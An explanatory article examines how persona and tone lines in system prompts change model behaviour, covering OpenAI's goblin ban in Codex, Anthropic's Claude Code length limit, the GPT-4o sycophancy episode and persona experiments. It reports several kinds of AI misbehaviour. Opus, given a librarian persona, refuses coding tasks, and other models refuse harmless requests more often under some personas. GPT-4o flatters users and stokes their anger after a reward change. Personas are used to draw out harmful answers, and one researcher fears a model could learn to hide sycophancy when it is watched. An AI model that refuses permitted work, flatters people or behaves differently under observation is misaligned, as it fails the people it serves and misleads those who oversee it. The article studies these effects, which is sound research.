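For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was its newest model when it published its account, so there was no later model in which to check whether these changes had worked.

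### The line in Codex's prompt

OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to bring up goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. Training was already under way, so they added a content rule to the prompt. The rule begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other animals and creatures, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

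OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version, including its prompt, so anyone could read the rule. A user called arb8020 posted it on X, and it spread quickly. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the rule appeared in the prompt twice, first directly after an instruction to make the tone of the answer match the model's personality. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies keep such prompts short, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the rule.

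Outside evidence soon supported this. Barron Roth, a product manager at Google, searched the messages of AI agents that ran on GPT-5.5. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*, he found more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, one of which referred to a flaw in his code. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, published a plot of how often successive GPT models used creature words. Its figures are more useful than Roth's because they cover many users and because Arena does not tell the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

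*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, reports an informal test that found almost no sign of the goblin habit. The test put short questions to five GPT models for about an hour and collected ten answers to each. GPT-5.5 chose the giraffe every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The post presents these results as evidence against a fault in training.

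The questions were probably the wrong ones, because one-word answers leave no room for metaphors. OpenAI had found goblins in metaphors, which models use to explain something messy, such as a bug or a contract. One commenter whose standing instructions asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour did get goblins from GPT-5.5, and got them every other turn after saying they were welcome. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the chart, since a request for wry humour resembles the Nerdy prompt.

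Codex's prompt may also have side effects. In the same tests, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The tester added the whole prompt, so its ban on goblins may have played no part in the change.

PC Gamer called the ban a band-aid. That is accurate for GPT-5.5, because the habit remains in the model's weights and the rule discourages it only where the prompt is present. Developers who used their own prompts got the model without the ban, as did visitors to Arena. OpenAI published no figures on how well the rule works in Codex. It did publish, as a joke for people who wanted the creatures back, a short command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from the prompt and then starts Codex. Anyone could also use the command to test the ban's effect by comparing Codex's output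 with and without it.

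## Brief style edits to Claude Code and GPT-4o

In April 2026, OpenAI used Codex's prompt to ban mentions of goblins, a habit that came from training. The same month, Anthropic removed a tone instruction about length from the prompt of its own coding agent, Claude Code, because it had made the agent slightly worse at programming. Few readers would have objected to the instruction. Anthropic published only one figure, but xAI had given none when it named the lines responsible after its ablations of July 2025.

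### The length limit

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files through tool calls, which are steps such as opening a file or running a test, and it usually writes some text between them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains that the new model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. To shorten its output, Anthropic used several methods, including training and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. It also added two sentences to the system prompt, one telling Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and the other limiting final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

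Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no harm in the evaluations it ran. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

The account doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks in it, or specify whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks. Even if a prompt edit has no effect, the scores before and after could differ by three points or more by chance in up to 30% of comparisons. When a company runs many evaluations, a chance drop in one can also cause a false alarm. The drop appeared in two models, which makes a false alarm less likely,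 but both models did the same tasks.

Anthropic also writes that the line caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes" but doesn't name those changes, so the 3% may not hold for other prompts.

### Two other faults

The same account describes two earlier faults in Claude Code that had nothing to do with the wording of its prompt.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
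| Lower default setting for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Users couldn't have told these changes apart. They saw only that Claude Code was doing worse work, and each change affected different people at different times. The bug, for example, began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own staff and evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

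The length limit can't explain the complaints Anthropic began investigating in early March, six weeks before the limit existed, and the other two faults can't explain new failures after 16 April, because Anthropic had already fixed them. But the limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to that model got the new instruction at the same time. People who stayed with Opus 4.6 could compare the same model with and without the limit, but they had only four days to do it. If the drop was three percentage points, a programmer who set 30 tasks in that time would have seen about one extra failure.

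### Why a limit on length might lower quality

Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems", which may help explain why the length limit did harm. Anthropic does not say how the limit did harm, so any fuller explanation is inference.

The most likely explanation is that the text between tool calls serves as working notes, so a finding written there can influence a much later step. Suppose Claude Code writes, "The test fails because the server stores London time and the report assumes local time. Changing the report breaks the invoices, so fix the import first." That is 26 words, one over the limit. If the model drops the second sentence to meet the limit, it may change the report ten steps later and break the invoices.

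The deletion bug gives this idea some support, since Claude became forgetful when it lost the record of its reasoning. But the bug deleted the model's thinking, which Claude Code stores separately from its remarks to the user, while the length limit did not mention thinking. The measured loss may have been small because the model had already made its plans in its thinking, so shorter remarks did little harm.

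The instruction to write briefly may also have made the model think less, check less or explain less in its code, although it asked for none of this. Anthropic could check for this by comparing the amount of thinking with and without the instruction, but it has published no such comparison.

A fixed limit probably does the most harm on difficult tasks. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes the model as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6, which seems to contradict the April account. They could both be true if Opus 4.7 writes less on easy questions and much more on hard ones. This would be consistent with the guide, which says the model matches length to the complexity of the task. If so, the limit would rarely have affected simple lookups and would have cut text mainly where the extra words were useful. The limit on text between tool calls had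 no exception for tasks that needed detail, unlike the limit on final responses.

Anthropic's later advice for Claude Opus 5 is to ask for responses that are "focused, brief, and concise", with a short reminder near the end of a long prompt. It sets no word counts, so the length of a response can vary with the difficulty of the task. Anthropic has not published a test comparing the two wordings.

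### Anthropic's new controls

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic on how to write a system prompt: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." The length limit had passed the tests, but they did not include the one it would fail. Anthropic promised these changes for Claude Code:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the system prompt.
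- It will continue ablations to learn the effect of each line.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Its instructions for developers now require that a change meant for one model apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

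The broader evaluations address this failure most directly because they revealed it. Under the rule about single models, users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would not have received a line written for Opus 4.7. A longer wait would have helped less, because Anthropic had already spent weeks on tests that could not detect the problem.

Three months later, Simon Willison interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team on stage. According to the transcript in Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, the system prompt now has an owner who must approve every edit. xAI staff bypassed this kind of check in May 2025. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team mainly tests whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests. It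 is still building evaluations of Claude's manner, to cover complaints such as Claude Code telling people to go to sleep or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue. A persona or tone instruction could therefore pass the coding tests and still change how the agent treats people.

Combinations of lines remain hard to test. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines in the September 2025 prompt. Removing each line in turn for three models would take 507 tests, but there are 14,196 pairs of lines. A 34-line prompt, about a fifth as long, would have only 561 pairs.

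### Shorter prompts and fewer prohibitions

Anthropic did make such a cut, though for other reasons. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Wu told Willison that older models still get the full prompt.

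Shihipar told Willison that the team now writes fewer "do not do this" instructions. He said Claude follows them very strongly and becomes confused when a user later asks for the opposite. Under the old prompt, for example, Claude was to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. This was a reasonable rule for earlier models, whose comments were often wrong, but some users want comments and some complicated code needs them. In records of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "DO NOT add comments" and an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate. The replacement instruction is to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

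Wu's explanation also applies to positive instructions. The team found some that were right about 90% of the time, such as always checking a change to the user interface. Checking might waste time when the change is a quick correction to wording. The team instead described when checking is useful and let the model decide. Willison pointed out that this depends on the model's judgement, and that models from a year earlier did not have good enough judgement.

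None of this isolates the effect of prohibitions. Anthropic also removed examples and repeated instructions, moved other material into files that Claude opens only when it needs them, and has not published an ablation of the prohibitions alone. "No measurable loss" also depends on what a company measures, since the length limit showed no measurable loss either until Anthropic ran broader tests. In advice that Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced tokens by 41–66% in a sample of its coding tests. But OpenAI attributes this to removing repetition and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, and doesn't mention prohibitions.

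The staff's explanation also differs from the suspicion that Bing's prompt suggested forbidden behaviour by naming it, because Shihipar's concern is that Claude obeys the prohibition too well. Both explanations could be true of different models. The team's experience is moderately good evidence that rigid prohibitions cause conflicts in Claude Code, but it is no evidence that they produce the behaviour they forbid.

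The advice may not last. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* summarises a talk in which Shihipar said early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, prompts then grew as models understood them better, and prompts are now shrinking again.

### The edit to GPT-4o's prompt

In April 2025, OpenAI used a tone instruction to suppress a fault that training had caused. On Friday 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company changed the system prompt late that night "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

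OpenAI did not publish either prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both, and Willison compared them. The earlier one told ChatGPT to adapt to the user over the conversation and "try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one instead told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

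The comparison suggested that the old line about the user's vibe had caused the flattery. OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin encouraged that reading when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". But Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI attributes the flattery to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

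The old line closely resembles the instruction xAI blamed for part of Grok's behaviour that July, which told Grok to reflect a post's tone. If the observers were right, ChatGPT had used the old line for some time without a comparable failure. The line could still have made the new model's flattery worse, since a model that training has made too eager to please might take "match the user's vibe" further than its predecessor did. OpenAI could have tested the old and new models with and without the line, but it has published no such test.

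It is also unclear which part of the edit helped. OpenAI deleted the request to match the user at the same time as it added a warning against flattery, and it gave no figures for the improvement. OpenAI began restoring the old model within a day, so outsiders had little time to study the flawed model under the new prompt.

OpenAI does not say exactly why the edit was not enough, but its description of the fault suggests that an instruction against flattery was too narrow. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the edit did not change the weights that produced this other behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes another risk in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). A company that tells a model not to be sycophantic can instead teach it "don't be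 sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to refine both its training methods and its system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

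## Experiments on what a persona instruction changes

OpenAI and Anthropic often edited a prompt while other things were changing, so outsiders could rarely tell what effect a single line had. Researchers can isolate that effect in experiments by keeping the model and questions fixed and varying only the persona line. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) was an early experiment of this kind, with 90 personas and more than half a million replies from gpt-3.5-turbo. Many of the requests asked the model to say something bad about a country, a religion or some other group. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the replies averaged 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person".

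A model that turns nasty when told to be a bad person is following its instructions, so this result shows that personas have a strong effect but not that they are brittle. The personas of well-known journalists are better evidence of a problem, because they averaged 0.29 even though the prompt only told the model to copy the journalist's style. Later studies have examined side effects like this more closely, using personas that few developers would worry about.

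### Names, colours and experts

Developers often begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an expert in math", hoping for better answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such lines on nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and compared the scores with the same models' scores without a persona. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the line helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The worst results came from Gemma-2-27B with very narrow experts, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation for a question on ancient history. With these personas, the model did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

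The researchers also tested persona lines that had nothing to do with the task. Some gave the model one of twelve names, and others gave it a preference, such as "Your favorite color is green." For each task, they compared the worst score among the names, or among the six colours, with the score without a persona. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and was usually a drop. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

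Taking the worst of several lines makes harm look more common than it would be for any one of them. If none of the six colours had any real effect, and each independently had a 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop by luck, at least one would still seem harmful in 14% of tasks (1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.14). The lowest figure in the study, for colours on Qwen2.5-3B, is also 14%, so colours may not have affected that model at all. Luck can't explain the 59% for colours on Llama-3.1-70B. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also averaged over all the irrelevant lines instead of picking the worst, and still found a significant drop.

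This is spill-over, since a favourite colour has no bearing on algebra. Llama-3.1-70B was one of the largest models in the study, and size made no significant difference to this weakness overall. Size did affect how well the remedies worked, one of which was to tell the model that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of its answers. The remedies reduced the problem in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters (the model's weights), but tended to lower the scores of smaller models.

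Based on these results, even the name of the bookshop's chatbot, Max, might make it somewhat less accurate. But the study only used tasks with a right answer, so it doesn't show whether a name would also change a chatbot's manner.

Small changes in a persona's wording can also affect how often a model refuses to answer. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and counted each model's refusals. Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% of the time as an "african-american person". The size of the gap depended on the model, and some personas that differed much more in meaning produced similar refusal rates.

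### Safer but less accurate

Personas can make a model safer but less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve personas on six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from a short sentence to a detailed paragraph. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. But a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

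The long safety persona named a character and also instructed the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to a content rule. It raised refusals by 17.7 percentage points. The shortest version was only "You are a safety monitor." That identity alone raised refusals by 8.9 points, about half as much.

The starting figure of 53.2% matches Qwen2.5-7B's result with an empty system prompt. Results for the other models vary widely. The table compares each model in its usual setup with the same model under the persona that best matched each task.

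| Model | Harmful requests refused on JailbreakBench | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% → 69.6% | 71.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% → 29.1% | 68.4% → 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% → 68.4% | 59.8% → 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0% → 0% | 53.1% → 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% → 0% | 52.6% → 34.4% |

Persona instructions are brittle in that their effect depends on the model. The same kind of persona raised refusals by ten points or more in two models but did not raise them in the other three. The two R1 models had further training on reasoning, which according to Hu and colleagues erased their safety training, so a safety persona had nothing left to strengthen.

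Most of Llama's 22-point loss on MMLU came from social science, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions described a capable and helpful assistant, and the same persona lowered Llama's score on the exam's miscellaneous subjects by only about six points. That description is very unlikely to have erased Llama's knowledge of social science, so the added text probably interfered with the test's scoring method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. If so, the drop is still a side effect of the persona line, but not a loss of knowledge.

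To explain the overall pattern, Hu and colleagues propose that personas strengthen what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, and interfere with facts and skills it learned in pretraining. Their open-ended tests only partly support this. As the theory predicts, scores out of 10 fell by 0.65 for coding and rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text. But they also rose by 0.40 for reasoning, which the theory counts among the abilities learned in pretraining. Hu and colleagues attribute this gain to better-structured answers, but almost any improvement could be said to involve better structure.

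*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) supports the more modest claim that personas change style more than ability. Across 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, it found only small overall differences in quality. With a role, the answers sounded more expert and were more structured, but they were harder to read and less direct. Roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. The questions were artificial, so the balance might differ for real users.

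Extra refusals are useful only if the requests are harmful, and JailbreakBench results can't show whether the safety monitor also refused ordinary questions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested personas based on race, religion, gender and disability on harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Qwen1.5-32B refused to rate a text 17.27% of the time when the prompt included a persona, and never when it didn't. Later Qwen models and the newest Llama models in the study almost never refused, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma. Replacing a model with its successor can therefore make these refusals less or more frequent.

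### The librarian

Three of these studies used only open models, most of them small. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were then Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships. Each model did twelve programming tasks five times under each of four system prompts, for a total of 480 replies. One prompt was neutral, and the others were short biographies of a thorough engineer called Maya, a minimalist engineer called Ron and a research librarian called Linnea. The percentages of tests passed are averages, and the changes in length are relative to the neutral prompt.

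| System prompt | Opus 4.8: tests passed | Opus 4.8: length of reply | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.2% | | 96.8% | |
| Maya | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
| Ron | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Linnea | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

As Linnea, Opus wrote in 55 of 60 replies that it was a librarian or that programming was not its field. Twelve of the 60 replies contained no code, including one that began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 wrote code in all 59 of its usable replies and never said that it was a librarian or that programming was not its field.

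Linnea's biography doesn't mention code or include an instruction to decline anything. Opus inferred how a librarian would react to a request for a program. This is spill-over, and the contrast with GPT-5.5 shows that it depends on the model. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the developer. A company that gave its coding tool a librarian's biography would be annoyed, while a bookshop might be glad if Max declined to write software.

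The figure of "a fifth of cases" also averages over very different tasks. All twelve replies without code came from three tasks that asked for a new program. Opus refused two of those tasks every time and the third in two of five attempts. It never refused to repair or reorganise existing code. If the twelve missing programs would have passed tests at the neutral prompt's average rate, they account for about 18 of the 25 points that Opus lost. The rest came from replies that contained code, and some of those programs may have been worse.

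Salomon and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance but decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them. They also note that five attempts at the same task are not independent. When they allowed for this, the difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on disclaimers is firmer, because Opus produced them in most attempts at each of the twelve tasks and GPT-5.5 never did.

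GPT-5.5 does respond to some personas, since its replies were 25% shorter under Ron. Ron's biography says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which works as a tone instruction. GPT-5.5 may respond more to what a persona text states than to what it implies. Deleting the sentence about short code and checking whether the replies grew longer again would test this, but Salomon and colleagues did not run that ablation.

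No persona improved either model's programs. The neutral prompt already scored above 90%, however, so there was little room for an improvement to show.

### Are persona lines unusually brittle?

For every experiment described so far, there could be a matching example of an ordinary instruction going wrong. Anthropic's limit of 25 words between tool calls, which involved no persona, made Claude Code slightly worse at programming. Showing that persona lines are *unusually* brittle requires comparing them with other edits of about the same size.

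Luz de Araujo and Roth compared their 162 personas with "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. The personas produced more varied results than the paraphrases for every model and every set of questions. With GPT-3.5, the best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart on a test of common misconceptions. The worst was a "person with fascism ideology". GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

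But unlike a paraphrase, a change from a helpful assistant to a fascist is meant to alter the prompt's meaning, so the wide spread partly shows that personas work as intended. *Stable Personas* (2026) has the same limitation as evidence of brittleness. Its models played simulated people, and the choice of persona explained about 90% of the variation in how strongly the assigned character came through, while the design of the prompt explained less than 1%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to stay in character regardless of the exact wording, but it does not measure unintended effects.

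By contrast, *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) found that the phrasing of the request changed the results more than the phrasing of the persona or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The study tested 48 combinations of these three factors on five small open models, using 41 personas and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The persona phrasings in the system prompt ranged from the bare words "a biologist" to an order to stay strictly in character.

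Some of those requests asked only for the number of the answer, while others also asked for an explanation. Writing an explanation gives the model space to work the problem out, so the requests differed in more than format. The ranking also covers only the wording around a persona, not the choice of persona. Guerra-Solano and Li tested that choice separately and found that its effect on accuracy varied between models. They also found more bias in the smallest Llama model than in the larger one.

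Their results are also a reason to be careful with the other studies. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only about one point on average between two randomly chosen combinations. But of the questions it got right in at least one combination, it got only 42% right in all 48. Some of this variation is random, because a third of the combinations used a high temperature, but a stable average can still hide a lot of change in individual answers. The best and worst personas also changed between a stable combination and an unstable one, so an experiment with only one phrasing may rank personas in an order that another phrasing would reverse.

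Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ranked four influences on refusals across 16 models. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and then the phrasing of the prompt. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas.

The overall averages hide the strong effect of a plain instruction to answer only with a label. A third of the prompts let the model answer freely, and the rest included that instruction. Qwen1.5-32B refused 51.98% of the time when it could answer freely and 17.27% of the time overall. Since 17.27 is almost exactly a third of 51.98, the model can hardly have refused under the other prompts. In that model, a short format rule prevented the refusals that a persona caused, so its effect was at least as strong as the persona's.

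Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, come closest to comparing persona lines with other lines in a system prompt. They built 1,000 system prompts by randomly combining lines of ten kinds, and tested them on three open models in five languages, with questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment. They estimated the effect of each kind of line using regression, a statistical method that separates the contributions of several causes.

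Prompt lines that assigned a role, set a style or prescribed particular behaviour were associated with lower accuracy and less consistent answers across languages. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that all three kinds sometimes made a model "prioritize stylistic conformity over task relevance", and occasionally took its reasoning off topic. Lines asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, while safety lines and compliments such as "You are smart and reliable" had no significant effect.

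On this evidence, persona lines do more damage than safety rules, but tone instructions and some ordinary instructions about behaviour also do damage. The comparison with safety rules is not quite fair, because a rule against harmful content is barely relevant to a mathematics exam. The safety monitor's effect on refusals suggests that a test with hostile or dangerous requests could give the opposite result.

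No published study appears to compare persona lines with content rules of similar length on the behaviour that made the news, such as insults, praise for Hitler or declarations of love. Most of the experiments measure exam scores, and they usually stop after one reply, so they can't show whether a persona's effect fades over a long conversation. None tests a model in a hostile thread like those where Migliarini and colleagues found Grok copying users' abuse. There is therefore some evidence that persona lines are unusually sensitive to rewording, little that they are unusually sensitive to changes in formatting, and none yet that they are unusually brittle in the situations that led to public failures.

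Even in a well-designed comparison, testers would have trouble deciding which edits are the same size. "You are a safety monitor" and "Use metric units throughout" are about equally long, but the first assigns the model a whole occupation. If testers match lines by length, persona lines will probably change the model's behavior more than other instructions do. That difference might disappear if they match lines by how much each is meant to change.

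## Whether prompted personas hold less firmly than trained ones

There is good evidence that prompted personas fade as a conversation grows, but it is much less clear whether personas trained into a model's weights hold more firmly. Many people believe that a prompted persona is only a thin layer over the assistant that post-training built. If so, it should fade, or give way to a user who pushes against it, sooner than a trained one.

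### Characters that fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in character, even if a user asked whether it was an AI. Each conversation ran for more than 100 exchanges. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

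The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, about 11 exchanges apart, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Any change in the answers therefore had to come from the conversation before the questions.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Each model's answers showed less of the character's knowledge and style, and became more like its answers with no persona. By the end, a program that searches for wording typical of one set of answers but not the other found 41% fewer differences than at the start. Larger models kept up their characters better, but the characters faded even in the largest. A model prompted to be a Socratic tutor, who asks questions and withholds answers, might start giving answers by the end of a long lesson.

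Fading also changed what the models refused. At first, models with a persona answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. As the conversations lengthened, they refused more harmful requests, until they refused almost as many as the models without a persona. Their refusals of harmless requests did not show a matching fall, and in the interviews they rose. Gemma 3 27B in one role was willing at the start to discuss how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 exchanges.

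The early willingness to answer harmful requests was probably less dangerous than it sounds, because the grading counted jokes as answers. When the researchers asked how to snipe a local politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the boss in *The Office*, talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. But Lestat's first answer to a question about how to kill someone painfully discussed where to strike.

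Very few people talk to a chatbot for 100 exchanges. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection. They also compared each prompted character only with the default assistant, which is itself a trained persona. Their results show that a model prompted to play Lestat drifted back toward the default assistant, but they don't show that a model post-trained to play Lestat would have stayed in character longer.

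### What pushes a model away from its default character

By contrast, Bing became less like an ordinary assistant during long sessions in 2023. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on measurements inside three open models.

A model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Lu and colleagues asked each model 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, using five system prompts per role. They averaged the activations for the answers in which the model fully took on the role and, separately, for its answers to the same questions as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant.

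If each point had only two numbers, the average role might be at (1, 1) and the assistant at (4, 1). The axis would then run along the first number, so an answer at (2, 5) would score 2, which is closer to the average role's 1 than to the assistant's 4. Its second number might reflect something unrelated, such as the topic.

A separate analysis looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the assistant's position, and found a similar direction in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were near the assistant's end, while bards, ghosts and tricksters were near the other.

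The researchers then tracked each model's position, without a system prompt, during conversations of up to 15 turns with another AI playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Practical questions kept the models near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and demands that they reflect on their own nature moved them away. Kevin Roose made this kind of demand when he asked Bing about its shadow self.

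This makes the two studies compatible. Recipes and travel plans are practical requests, and prompted characters faded fastest in conversations full of practical requests. A long conversation can therefore weaken a prompted character or draw the model away from its trained one, depending on what the user talks about. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character, so the trained character underneath a prompted persona is not very firm either.

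### Prompts that ask for another character

A persona instruction deliberately moves a model away from its assistant persona, which an emotional conversation can do by accident. To test whether this leads to harm, Lu and colleagues asked a model a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Distance therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant seems to make bad behaviour possible, but whether it happens depends heavily on the character.

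Characters chosen for their willingness to do harm were far worse. Prompts that assigned such a persona, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. A persona prompt can evidently have a very strong effect on the first reply, even if that effect later fades.

This suggests that a character close to the default assistant is a safer choice for developers. A bookseller who gives patient advice is probably closer than Max, who does not suffer fools. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like the default assistant included "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". Nobody has measured Max, and the study did not include Grok, whose prompts asked for a similar manner.

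The researchers also tested a way to limit the movement, which they call activation capping. It sets a floor, *τ*, for the model's score on the axis. If *h* is the model's activations and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the score. In the two-number example, with a floor of 3, an answer at (2, 5) moves to (3, 5), while one at (4, 5) stays where it is. Only the score on the axis changes.

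Capping reduced harmful answers to the malicious persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so capping might do somewhat worse on new prompts. Even from the lowest starting rate, 65.3%, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% of answers harmful.

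With capping, Qwen still agreed to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, but it refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. A company that runs its own model could use capping to make an unusual character safer, at the risk of making it blander, but the method isn't available to developers who can only write a prompt for someone else's model.

### Behaviour trained under one prompt

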